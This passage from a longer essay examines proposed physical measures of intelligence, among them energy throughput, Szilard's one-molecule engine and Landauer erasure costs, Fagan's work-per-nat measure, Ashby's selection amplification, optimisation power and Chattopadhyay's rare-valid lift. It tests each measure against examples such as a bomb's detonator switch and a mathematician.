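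Weber complained that Ostwald never explained how finding new energy relates to using it efficiently. Lotka later suggested an answer, at least for organisms. When the energy supply is fixed, the species that uses energy more economically wins, but when the supply can grow, the winner between two equally economical species is the one better at tapping new sources. Weber accepted that physical and chemical balance sheets for economic processes are worth drawing up, but he objected to treating them as the foundation of everything else.

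### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, is a modern successor to Ostwald's ambition. Its supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In a statement of principles published in July 2022, he and a pseudonymous co-author claimed that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and dissipate free energy, and that life and intelligence are products of this tendency. They urged people to go along with it by building larger and smarter civilisations that find and use more free energy. The movement's supporters often measure progress on Kardashev's scale. In a manifesto of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen, an ally of the movement, called for a feedback loop in which intelligence and energy increase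 each other without limit.

None of this quite defines intelligence by how much energy a system uses. In Andreessen's loop, intelligence and energy increase each other, so they must be different things. The movement claims that intelligence is good at obtaining free energy, and judges that obtaining more of it is good.

The physics gives less support to that judgement than the founders suggest. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease, but free energy doesn't have to run down as fast as possible or by way of intelligent beings. The law allows a fallen tree to rot over decades or burn in an afternoon. Verdon has also drawn on the physicist Jeremy England, who argued that matter driven by an outside source of energy can come to absorb it better. But England's claim is about what can happen under particular conditions, so it doesn't show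 what people should want.

Weber had made the same objection to Ostwald, who drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same law. Ostwald saw the constant loss of free energy as a reason to conserve it, and he regarded burning up the coal reserves as squandering an inheritance. Since the same law has inspired calls both to conserve energy and to accelerate its use, the advice must come from something other than the law.

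Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose that direction deliberately. The two definitions of intelligence differ in the same way, because a civilisation could move up Kardashev's scale by using more energy without doing anything that anyone in it wanted.

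### Control as the means, throughput as the result

The two definitions can be partly reconciled if better control of energy usually leads a system to use more of it. The LessWrong contributor argues that it does, though not always immediately or in proportion. Lotka makes a similar argument.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, by Peter Fagan of the University of Edinburgh, defines intelligence as goal-directed work per nat of information irreversibly processed. A system's rate of goal-directed work is therefore its intelligence multiplied by the rate at which it irreversibly processes information. A system that gets 10 joules of such work from each nat will do more than one that gets 5 if both process information at the same rate, but the second can match the first by processing twice as fast. So the amount of goal-directed work a system does doesn't tell us how intelligent it is.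 Its total energy use is a worse guide, because that includes the energy it wastes.

Even if the contributor is right, high energy use is only evidence of intelligence, as a fever is of infection. Doctors can test for infection directly, so they know that some fevers have other causes. In the same way, we can call a poor society inventive only if we can recognise inventiveness by something other than energy use.

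High energy use has causes other than skill often enough to matter. Iceland and Qatar are among the countries that use the most energy per person, and both have large natural supplies: volcanic heat in Iceland and an enormous gas field in Qatar. Exploiting either takes skill, but the same skill would have produced much less energy in a country without these resources. Ranking societies by energy use therefore credits them for their geology as well as their skill.

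A society can also raise its energy use by running down its stock of fuel. Suppose two islands each have 1,000 people and a forest of 100,000 tonnes of wood that grows by 2 per cent a year. The people of the first island cut only the 2,000 tonnes that grow back. At 18 million joules per kilogram, this gives them about 1.1 million watts, or 1,100 watts each, indefinitely. The people of the second island cut 10,000 tonnes a year and get five times the power, but after about eleven years they have no forest left.

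For those eleven years the second island ranks higher by throughput, and White's law gives the same ranking unless the second island's tools are much worse. A throughput theorist can average over a longer period, as with the bomb. The second island burns about 113,000 tonnes in all, which the first takes 56 years to match. Over any shorter period the second island still ranks higher, even though it may have no power for most of that time. Over a century the first island ranks higher. The theorist would have to say how long a period to use, and energy figures don't settle that.

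Depleting a resource isn't always foolish, either. If the second island had used its extra wood to build windmills that would power it for centuries, cutting the forest might have been a very clever decision. The record of energy use over the eleven years would look the same with or without the windmills. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to know what the islanders were trying to achieve, what they knew, and how they would have fared with the same forest but without that knowledge.

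## The one-molecule engine, where information has an exact value in energy

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine in which the goal, the knowledge and the value of that knowledge can all be stated exactly, although nobody can measure them exactly for the islanders. The engine's goal is to lift a weight, the knowledge is one bit, and without that bit the engine does no useful work on average.

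### How the engine works

Szilard was simplifying an older puzzle. *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1867, when James Clerk Maxwell imagined someone who could observe the molecules of a gas and act on those observations. This observer, whom physicists call Maxwell's demon, could apparently break the second law of thermodynamics. The law implies that no engine can keep running just by turning heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work, so a ship can't cross the Atlantic powered only by heat from the seawater.

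Szilard's engine is a box containing a single gas molecule, which flies about at random and exchanges energy with the warm walls. The operator runs it in four steps:

1. She slides a partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in one half, but she doesn't know which.
2. She measures which half it is in and records the answer. Both were equally likely, so she gains one bit.
3. She attaches a weight so that it rises as the partition moves into the empty half, and lets the molecule push the partition slowly to the end of the box. The molecule loses a little energy with each push and regains it from the walls.
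4. She erases her record so that the memory is ready for the next cycle.

The work from the third step follows from the gas law. A single molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *Information flow and entropy production on Bayesian networks* (2015) adds up this pressure as the gas expands from half the box to the whole of it:

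*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*′) d*V*′ from *V*/2 to *V* = *kT* ln 2.

The size of the box doesn't matter, because the energy depends only on the ratio of the two volumes. At 300 kelvin (27°C), *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one bit yields 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The engine would need more than three trillion cycles to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre.

A measurement yields no work if the operator already knows the result. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles, gives the example of a box containing two identical fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. A law of quantum mechanics forces one into each half, so the operator learns nothing by looking and can extract no work.

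### The cost of clearing the memory

After the third step, the gas is back where it started, the weight is higher and the walls have supplied *kT* ln 2 of heat. This would break the second law if nothing else had changed, but the operator still has a record of which half the molecule was in.

Szilard assumed that measurement itself dissipates energy, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025). Later physicists, chiefly Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, attributed the unavoidable dissipation to erasing the record, because an instrument can in principle copy the molecule's position into a blank memory without wasting energy.

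To see why erasing takes energy, suppose the memory is a second one-molecule box, with the molecule on the left for "left" and on the right for "right". Erasing it requires a procedure that leaves the molecule on the left wherever it began. The operator can take out the partition, which gives the molecule the whole box, and then push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. This compression is the engine's expansion in reverse, so it takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit always releases at least this much heat. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) analyzes the whole cycle and finds that erasing the record uses exactly the work the expansion supplied.

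The operator could put off spending energy on erasure by using fresh memory for every cycle. A blank gigabyte would last her eight billion cycles, which would yield 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules in total. But someone had to spend energy to blank it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), who propose measuring learning in bits per joule, therefore argue that the boundary must include the supply of blank memory. Otherwise, a system can appear to acquire information for almost no energy.

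### When the measurement may be wrong

Suppose the operator's instrument gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If she always moved the partition to the end of the box, then whenever the instrument was wrong she would have to squeeze the molecule into no space, which would take infinite work. She does best to stop when the half she thinks is occupied has grown to 90 per cent of the box. When she is right, the gas expands from 50 to 90 per cent of the box and she gains *kT* ln 1.8, or 0.59 *kT*. When she is wrong, she compresses it from 50 to 10 per cent and loses *kT* ln 5, or 1.61 *kT*. Her average gain is 0.37 *kT*, about 53 per cent of what a perfect instrument would give her.

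*Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control* (2011) gives the formula for any error rate ε:

*W* = *kT* [ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)].

The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the molecule's position and the operator's record, in nats. It is 0.37 nats (0.53 bits) when the instrument is wrong one time in ten, and zero when it is wrong half the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts works the same way. With an instrument that is right 80 per cent of the time, an operator who stops the partition at 80 per cent gains 0.28 *kT* ln 2 per cycle on average. If she is overconfident and stops it at 99 per cent, she loses 0.34 *kT* ln 2 on average. The honest and exaggerated weather forecasts scored −0.72 and −1.34 bits, which are 0.28 bits above and 0.34 bits below the −1 bit that an even guess would score.

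Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved a limit that covers far more than one molecule in a box. For a system whose surroundings are at temperature *T*,

*W* ≤ −Δ*F* + *kT* *I*,

where *W* is the average work extracted, −Δ*F* is the decrease in the system's free energy, and *I* is the mutual information that the measurement provides. If nobody measures anything, *I* is zero and this becomes the ordinary second law, under which the work can't exceed the free energy used up. Measurement raises the limit by *kT* for each nat. The limit doesn't depend on how the controller is built, but it also leaves out the energy that the controller uses.

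At everyday scales the extra term is tiny. To double the 0.4 million joules of work available from the hot bath, someone would have to learn roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ bits about the positions and speeds of its molecules and use them all perfectly.

### A score for control

Sagawa and Ueda's bound suggests a way to measure how well a system controls energy. Take the work it gains from information and divide it by the most that the information could have provided:

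control quality = (*W* + Δ*F*) / (*kT* *I*).

A perfectly run Szilard engine scores 1. An operator who looks at the molecule and then does nothing scores 0, and one who moves the partition the wrong way scores below 0. The score is a plain number, so it fully meets Carnap's requirement of exactness.

However, it measures how well a system uses its information, not how much information it has. The operator with the faulty instrument also scores 1, because 0.37 *kT* is the most energy anyone could get from 0.37 nats. To compare her with an operator who has a perfect instrument, we also need to know how much information each has.

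### The experiments

For most of the twentieth century, Szilard's engine was only a thought experiment. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) reported the first working version in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a joined pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. An electric field made some angles easier to reach than others, like a spiral staircase with very low steps. Water molecules knocked the pair about, so it sometimes jumped up a step but more often fell down one.

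Every 44 milliseconds, a camera recorded the beads' position. If they were in a particular region, a computer switched the field so that they tended to settle on the next step up. Otherwise it left the field alone. Under this control, the beads climbed the staircase. They were in the chosen region in 5.9 per cent of the measurements, so each measurement gave 0.22 nats of information on average. The beads gained 0.062 *kT* more free energy per cycle than the switching supplied as work, which gives a score of 28 per cent.

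The computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds. When the researchers made it wait longer, the beads gained less, and after a long enough wait they went down the stairs instead. The camera still collected information just as well, but the beads had moved by the time the computer acted on it.

In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closer to Szilard's design. They replaced the two halves of the box with two tiny metal islands, cooled to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, and one extra electron that could hop between them. A detector located the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, the electron began to hop again and drew heat from its surroundings, and this heat became work. Over 2,944 cycles, the average yield was 75 per cent of *kT* ln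 2. Cycles with correct feedback yielded about 90 per cent, but the occasional error lost far more energy than a good cycle gained.

Koski and colleagues also calculated that trapping the electron without first finding out where it was would take 1.55 *kT* ln 2 of work per cycle on average. Measured against that baseline, the bit is worth 2.3 *kT* ln 2. The bound still holds, even though this value is higher, because its baseline is doing nothing, which neither uses nor yields work. The score depends on choosing the right baseline, even for this engine.

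The efficiency also depends on what counts as information. Paneru, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Lossless Brownian information engine*, reported an efficiency of 98.5 per cent over 100,000 cycles. They held a plastic bead in water with a laser and measured its position to within a nanometre. Whenever the bead had drifted more than 14 nanometres to one side, they moved the laser's focus 28 nanometres in that direction. This yielded an average of 0.197 *kT* of work per cycle. But they calculated the efficiency by dividing that work by the 0.200 nats of "available" information, which excludes information this feedback method could not use.

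Other ways of counting the information give much lower scores. The controller only acts on whether the bead has passed the 14-nanometre mark, which it has about 31 per cent of the time. That answer carries 0.62 nats, which gives a score of 32 per cent, close to Toyabe's. The bead's position to the nearest nanometre carries about 4.75 nats, which gives a score of 4 per cent. All three figures are correct. The lowest is so far below the highest because the engine wasted almost nothing that its design allowed it to use, but the design didn't use most of what the instrument recorded.

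Goerlich and colleagues observe in their review that in most experiments on this scale, the extracted energy turns back into heat because nothing outside the engine receives it. Later the same year, Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Piston-Like Information Engine I*, used an engine of this kind to push something. Their box had walls of laser light 16 micrometres long and contained eight glass-like beads. A wall moved inwards only when the strip beside it was empty, so it compressed the group without pushing any bead. The team studied the compression in six separate stages rather than one continuous run, and calculated that halving the area stored 7.26 *kT*. When they removed the wall, the beads spread out and pushed a larger bead, doing 3.16 *kT* of work on it.

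Their analysis also shows that getting the most work from each measurement means accepting a lower score. If the strip is empty with probability *p*, each measurement yields an average of −*kT* *p* ln *p* of work. This peaks at 0.37 *kT* when *p* is 1/*e*, or 37 per cent. Each measurement then provides 0.66 nats of information, so the score is 56 per cent. A wider strip that is empty only 1 per cent of the time raises the score to 82 per cent but reduces the yield to 0.05 *kT* per measurement.

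None of these figures includes the energy that the equipment uses. *Maxwell's demon and the management of ignorance in stochastic thermodynamics* (2015) makes this objection to the staircase experiment, and Toyabe and colleagues say that their demon is a set of macroscopic devices such as computers. If the camera and computer drew 100 watts, they would use 4.4 joules in each cycle, about 2 × 10²² times the energy the beads gained. The experiment therefore shows good control of energy only if we count the beads and leave out the rest of the laboratory.

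### Memory that does not help prediction

Szilard's operator uses her bit immediately. Most systems that respond to their surroundings also carry traces of the past that they may never use. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated what such traces cost. They considered a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, while a changing signal pushes it about. The system's state at any moment carries some information about the signal's present value, which they call memory, and some about its next value, which they call predictive power. They call the difference nostalgia. When the signal changes, the average dissipation is

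*W*(dissipated) = *kT* (*I*(memory) − *I*(predictive)).

Suppose the signal has two values and the system's state always matches the current one, so its memory is one bit. If a coin toss decides each new value, that bit doesn't help predict the next value, and the system wastes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 kelvin. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, the state carries 0.53 bits about the next value, and the minimum falls to 1.35 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the signal alternates regularly, the current value determines the next one, and the minimum is zero.

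The system also loses energy as it adjusts to each new value of the signal, so the nostalgia sets only a minimum on the energy lost over a whole run. Quenneville and Sivak found in simple models that the nostalgia accounts for all of the lost energy when the signal changes very slowly (*Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, 2018). Still and colleagues also use the nostalgia to raise Landauer's minimum, because a device that erases information must release heat for its nostalgia as well as for the bits it erases.

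This links prediction to the efficient use of energy, and Still and colleagues conclude that anything with a memory must predict to be as efficient as possible. But a stone that keeps no trace of the signal also has no nostalgia, so low nostalgia isn't a sign of intelligence. The result also assumes that the system has no effect on the signal, so it doesn't apply to most steering.

The minimum is also very low compared with the energy brains use. At body temperature, 20 watts, which is roughly what a brain runs on, is enough to meet the minimum for about 7 × 10²¹ bits of nostalgia every second. Even if the brain has 10¹⁵ connections between its cells, that is 7 million bits per connection per second. Almost all of the brain's energy must therefore go to something else, so this result can't explain why one mathematician got more done in a week than her colleague.

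### Heat and fuel

If the score for control quality defined intelligence, Koski's circuit would be more intelligent than the mathematician. The circuit gets 75 per cent of the possible work out of its bit, while she gets none out of hers because she isn't trying to extract work from the random motion of molecules. The score makes "control of energy through information" exact by fixing work as the goal, and energy belongs in the score only because the engine's purpose is to produce work.

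The conversion rate of *kT* per nat also applies only when the surroundings have a definite temperature. *Piston-Like Information Engine II* (2026) reports a version of the laser-box engine that compresses a group of small self-propelled robots instead of beads. Each robot keeps moving in one direction for a while rather than jiggling at random, and the work per measurement does not follow the formula −*p* ln *p*. Living things also move under their own power, so the formula may not hold for groups of them either.

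The greatest limitation of Szilard's engine is that it has no fuel, so all its work comes from thermal fluctuations. The term *kT* *I* limits only the work that information can add from those fluctuations. The −Δ*F* term covers stored energy, such as that in food, petrol or explosives, and can be as large as the store. Sagawa and Ueda's bound therefore does not limit how much stored energy a single bit can release.

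## The detonator: one bit that releases a great deal of energy

Suppose an operator has a switch that detonates one kiloton of TNT, which stores 4.2 × 10¹² joules. Her choice of whether to press it is one bit. In a Szilard engine at room temperature, one bit yields at most *kT* ln 2 of work. The explosion releases about 10³³ times as much energy.

If controlling energy well means directing a lot of it with little information, the switch that sets off a bomb may rank above a mathematician. The control definition would then have the same problem as the throughput definition, which failed because it ranks the bomb above her.

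### Fagan's measure

Fagan's definition of intelligence, goal-directed work per nat of irreversibly processed information, is exact enough to test on a detonator. He writes it as

χ = *W* / *I*,

where *W* is in joules and *I* is in nats.

Fagan calculates *W* by taking the work that crosses the system's boundary and subtracting any change the system causes in its surroundings' "structural capacity", roughly their ability to do work. Burning fuel in the surroundings lowers that capacity, so it adds to *W*. He compares the result with a passive baseline, in which the system has no active influence across its boundary.

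Some of a system's effects may have nothing to do with its goal. Fagan therefore gives a second version of the measure that includes a goal projection. This mathematical filter keeps only the effects that serve a goal specified from outside. If the goal is to raise a crate, the filter keeps the work of lifting it and removes the noise of the motor.

*I* is the information that the system destroys, for example by overwriting a memory. Fagan calculates it by dividing the entropy the system produces by Boltzmann's constant. A person who gives off 100 joules of heat in a room at 300 kelvin therefore destroys 2.4 × 10²² nats of information. Fagan also allows a coarser description that counts only changes between the states that matter for the task, which can lower the figure but never raise it.

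### Scoring the switch

Fagan doesn't discuss detonators, so the scores below are illustrations, not his results. They assume that the explosion is the goal and that all 4.2 × 10¹² joules count, because the TNT would not have exploded otherwise.

If the boundary encloses only the switch, and firing it irreversibly processes one bit, *I* is 0.69 nats and the score is 6 × 10¹² joules per nat. Including the operator's body for one second, at 100 watts, lowers the score to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per nat. If the boundary also encloses the explosive, nearly all the heat comes from the explosion, so the same 4.2 × 10¹² joules count as both work and heat, and the score is about *kT* per nat.

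We can score the mathematician too. Writing out a proof in pencil takes perhaps 100 joules of work, while her body gives off about 60 million joules of heat in a week.

| What the boundary encloses | Nats processed irreversibly | Joules per nat |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.69 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Switch and operator, for one second | 2.4 × 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Switch, operator and explosive | 1 × 10³³ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
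| Mathematician, for one week | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ |

Moving the boundary changes the detonator's score by a factor of more than 10³³, but even its lowest score is about 600,000 times the mathematician's. A coarser description of her brain would raise her score, but even if she processed only one nat all week, 100 joules of pencil work would give her a score of 100, far below the switch's 6 × 10¹².

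The switch's score also depends on how we describe it. Pressing a button with a force of 3 newtons through 2 millimetres takes 6 millijoules. If all of that becomes heat inside the switch, it amounts to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ nats and the score falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶. The operator's score depends on the length of time over which we count her body. If we include a year spent waiting beside the button, her score falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, even though she responds to the order in the same way.

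Any measure that divides by information or heat can give an enormous score to a system that uses very little information or releases very little heat. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a different ratio, which measures how efficiently a system acquires useful internal structure, and acknowledges that it grows without limit as the dissipated work approaches zero. To keep the score finite, the paper treats Landauer's minimum as a floor, but the switch's score of 6 × 10¹² already assumes that floor. The ratio's numerator would exclude the switch, because a switch doesn't acquire any useful structure when someone presses it.

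### Whether the goal or the boundary excludes the bomb

Fagan's goal projection gives the right ranking if the goal is to prove a theorem, since none of the explosion's energy helps with that. But someone has to specify the goal, and explosions are useful for some goals. In the 1960s the United States tested nuclear explosives for digging harbours and canals. If the goal is to excavate a harbour and only 1 per cent of the energy goes into lifting rock, the switch still scores 6 × 10¹⁰ joules per nat. Weber's objection to Solvay applies here too, because we can't determine which goal to choose by measuring energy.

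The problem remains even when two people have the same goal. Suppose two engineers want to move the same hill. One surveys the rock, processes a billion bits, and places ten tonnes of explosive where it will work best. The other skips the survey and sets off a kiloton. Both move the same amount of rock, so their goal-directed work is equal. If we count only the bits each of them processed in planning and firing, the careless engineer scores a billion times higher. The extra explosive doesn't lower his score because it is outside the boundary.

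Fagan has a rule for choosing the boundary. The parts inside must form one connected system, and outside influences must enter only through the interface. The interface must also preserve the internal states the system needs for its task and leave out variables that add overhead without improving prediction or control. Among the boundaries that qualify, he favours the one that gives the highest values for intelligence and for a companion measure, which divides the same work by the information the system preserves.

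This rule seems to favour drawing the boundary round the switch. The switch is a connected object, the operator's finger acts on it through the button, and its two positions are the only states it needs. Adding her body or the explosive increases the energy used to process information without increasing the work. The rule therefore selects the highest-scoring of the three descriptions. This also fits Fagan's view that intelligence grows by concentrating the energy used to process information in small interventions with large effects, of which a detonator is an extreme example.

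Fagan also argues that a system that destroys its own useful structure will lose intelligence in the long run, because it has to rebuild that structure. This might count against a bomb, but the switch can survive the explosion if it is at the far end of a long cable. Even a destroyed switch keeps its score if nobody rebuilds it, since it processes no more information.

In his discussion of AI safety, Fagan proposes separate limits on how fast a system may do work and how fast it may process information irreversibly. He recognises that a system with modest intelligence, on his measure, could still have a dangerous amount of power. That distinction is sensible, but his measure doesn't preserve it. The numerator is in joules, so doubling the TNT at the far end of the cable doubles the switch's measured intelligence.

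One solution is to stop measuring work in joules. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), which uses Fagan's framework, expresses work in nats when the task is to turn symbols into other symbols. Useful work then means matching inputs to suitable outputs. By this measure, the switch does at most one bit of work however much TNT it controls, because it distinguishes between only two outcomes. According to the paper, anyone who knows the physical machine could relate this measure back to energy.

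### Amplifying power and amplifying selection

In 1956, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby separated the control of energy from the choice of outcomes. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he asked whether people could build machines that solve problems beyond human ability.

A machine can deliver more work than its operator puts in, though an engineer in the Middle Ages might have denied it. Ashby's example is a stoker who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but burning the coal can release far more energy than lifting it takes. The stoker uses his own small power to bring a larger source into action, an arrangement Ashby calls a power amplifier.

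Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because he saw solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possibilities. Producing possibilities is easy. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as code, the equation appears more than 100,000 times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. But false equations appear just as readily. A child who doodles the correct one by accident isn't a mathematician, because she could just as easily have written that the sum is 2.

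The amount of selection depends on the number of alternatives. In Ashby's example, a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and asks his secretary to ring Green, which is a one-bit selection. She then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Ashby counts this as amplification because the man's one bit led to 15.6 bits of selection.

The detonator amplifies power enormously but does not amplify selection. The operator puts in 6 millijoules with her finger and the explosion releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules, a gain of 7 × 10¹⁴. But she makes a one-bit choice, to fire or not, and it selects only one bit of outcome, an explosion or no explosion. The secretary may use less energy than it takes to boil a kettle, yet she amplifies selection more than fifteenfold.

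Counting selection therefore separates the detonator from the secretary, which Fagan's measure can't do. But selecting from a large set is not much of an achievement if the information needed is already available. The secretary finds the number because someone else printed the directory in alphabetical order. A simple computer program could find it too, with about 16 comparisons that each halve the remaining names.

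### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky made a count of this kind into a general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from 2008. Take all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the system prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The optimisation power in bits is

−log₂(share at least as good).

A system that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has an optimisation power of 10 bits. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, but optimisation power itself can be calculated without knowing how much energy the system used.

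To calculate it, we have to decide how to weight each possible outcome. We could treat all possible states as equally likely, or use the probability of each outcome if the system had done nothing. This choice can change whether a bomb or a proof ranks higher.

Suppose the mathematician's proof is 1,000 symbols long, written with Ashby's 50 signs. There are about 2⁵⁶⁴⁴ strings of that length. If as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them would prove the theorem, her optimisation power is about 4,600 bits, measured against a random choice in which every string is equally likely.

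The bomb scores much lower against the same baseline. Once the energy of the explosion has spread into surroundings at 300 kelvin, entropy has risen by about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ joules per kelvin, or 1.5 × 10³³ bits. For every microscopic arrangement in which the TNT is intact, there are roughly 2 to the power of 1.5 × 10³³ in which it has exploded. Almost all possible states are therefore exploded ones, so reaching one scores practically no bits.

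If we use the default probability instead, the bomb looks more impressive. Suppose the TNT has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident in a year. Its chance of doing so in any particular second is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so making it explode in that second has an optimisation power of 45 bits. Suppose also that a colleague of the mathematician has an even chance of proving the same theorem this week without her help. If the goal is for someone to prove it, her success has an optimisation power of only one bit.

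| Baseline | Bomb | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| All possible states equally likely | about 0 bits | about 4,600 bits |
| What would have happened anyway | 45 bits | 1 bit |

The default probability is a good guide to how much difference the mathematician made, but a poor guide to her intelligence. If her colleague falls ill, her optimisation power goes up although her proof is the same. Treating all states as equally likely avoids this problem and gives the better ranking here. However, it also credits her for things that took no skill, such as using symbols from the right alphabet. The result also depends on how we describe the states. We counted symbols for the proof and molecular arrangements for the bomb, and the measure gives no reason to think these counts are comparable.

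The measure has other problems. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan considered definitions under which a thing is an optimiser if some outcome ranks much higher than it would without that thing. A bottle cap would qualify, because without it the water in the bottle would probably end up elsewhere. Filan's liver would also qualify as an optimiser of his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money without it.

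Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) suggests a way to exclude the cap. It requires an optimising system to keep moving towards its target even if disturbed. Spilled water doesn't return to the bottle, so the cap no longer qualifies. This test is better, but passing it isn't enough for intelligence, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push.

Another problem is that optimisation power depends only on how the outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose 1,024 treatments exist for a disease and a doctor picks the best. Her choice scores 10 bits whether it saves a thousand more lives than the next best treatment or only one.

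### Rare but valid outcomes

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) also measures how much a system changes the probability of outcomes, but counts only outcomes that are both rare and "valid". Rarity alone wouldn't be enough, because random noise also produces rare events. A string of random letters is very unlikely to occur twice, but producing one takes no intelligence.

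Suppose a set of valid outcomes has a small probability δ under passive conditions, and the system raises this to *P*. Chattopadhyay calls the fractional increase the system's rare-valid lift:

lift = (*P* − δ) / δ.

If an outcome would happen one time in 1,000 by itself and a system brings it about half the time, the lift is 499. A system that always succeeds has a lift of 1/δ − 1, where δ is the outcome's probability without the system. Adding 1 to this and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the system's optimisation power. Lift handles luck better than optimisation power does because it uses the probability of success over many attempts rather than the result of one. Someone who wins a lottery with an ordinary ticket hasn't changed the odds, so their lift is zero.

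Chattopadhyay estimates the lift of very different systems:

| System | Rare-valid lift |
|---|---|
| Passive gas | 0 |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 |
| Controller acting over 7 to 10 stages | about 130 to 1,000 |
| GPT-5 writing sentences | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Expert human writing sentences | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Maxwell's demon reducing a gas's entropy by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin | about 10³¹⁴⁶ |

The human figure starts from an estimate that English has about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable sentences of ordinary length. Chattopadhyay guesses that 10 million of these are exemplary, based on 2,000 great books with 5,000 sentences each. The probability that a random interpretable sentence is exemplary would then be 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. He assumes, without measuring it, that an expert trying to produce exemplary text succeeds every time, which gives a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴.

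The estimate for GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, is weaker still. Chattopadhyay compares the entropy rate of its prose, meaning the average information per character, with that of books from Project Gutenberg. GPT-5's prose has 0.74 bits per character and the books have 0.77. The difference is 3 bits over 100 characters, so he estimates that GPT-5 is eight times less likely than the expert to write an exemplary sentence. But entropy rate measures how unpredictable a text is, not how good it is. Random typing with 26 letters and a space has 4.75 bits per character, so the same calculation would make it 2³⁹⁸ times more likely than the expert to produce exemplary prose, which is impossible for a probability. Chattopadhyay calls the figure a rough estimate, and suggests elsewhere in the paper that a classifier, unit tests or a proof checker could judge validity directly.

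The switch has a lift too. If the TNT has a 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of exploding by itself in a given second, and pressing the switch makes it almost certain to explode, the lift is 3 × 10¹³, about half the figure for GPT-5. If a chemist makes the explosive a hundred times less likely to go off by accident, the lift rises to 3 × 10¹⁵, which is higher than the expert's, even though the switch hasn't changed.

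Whether the explosion counts depends on what "valid" means. Chattopadhyay says that it means physically admissible in a physical system, and that it may mean viable or functional in a biological system. For text, it may mean grammatical, coherent, factually consistent and relevant. An explosion is physically possible, so it is valid in the physical sense. If the system is a village beside the explosive, and validity requires the villagers to survive, the explosion is not valid. If the system is a quarry, and validity requires loosening the rock, it is valid. The word therefore excludes an explosion only if someone decides that the explosion is unwanted.

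Chattopadhyay could reply that a switch lacks self-simulation, which he argues is necessary for high lift. A system with self-simulation models a world that includes itself and its own possible actions. He proves a theorem that limits a system's lift by how accurately its model identifies the rare, valid futures. But the theorem applies to lift calculated inside the system's own simulation, and it assumes that the system can't raise the probability of any valid future that its model has missed. The switch violates this assumption because it makes the explosion likely without identifying anything. We could add self-simulation to the definition as a separate requirement, but then lift alone would not measure intelligence.

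Chattopadhyay acknowledges that the measure requires explicit choices of baseline, validity, level of description and resolution, and that a poor baseline can raise or lower the result. He regards these choices as conditions of measurement, not defects. That is reasonable for comparing two controllers in the same factory, but the choices largely determine the result when comparing a switch, a language model and a novelist.

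His measure is thermodynamic because it connects changes in probability to the entropy costs of measurement, memory and control. But energy doesn't appear in the formula for lift. The demon's entropy reduction of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin corresponds to only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 300 kelvin, yet its score is vastly higher than the switch's.

### Who earns the credit

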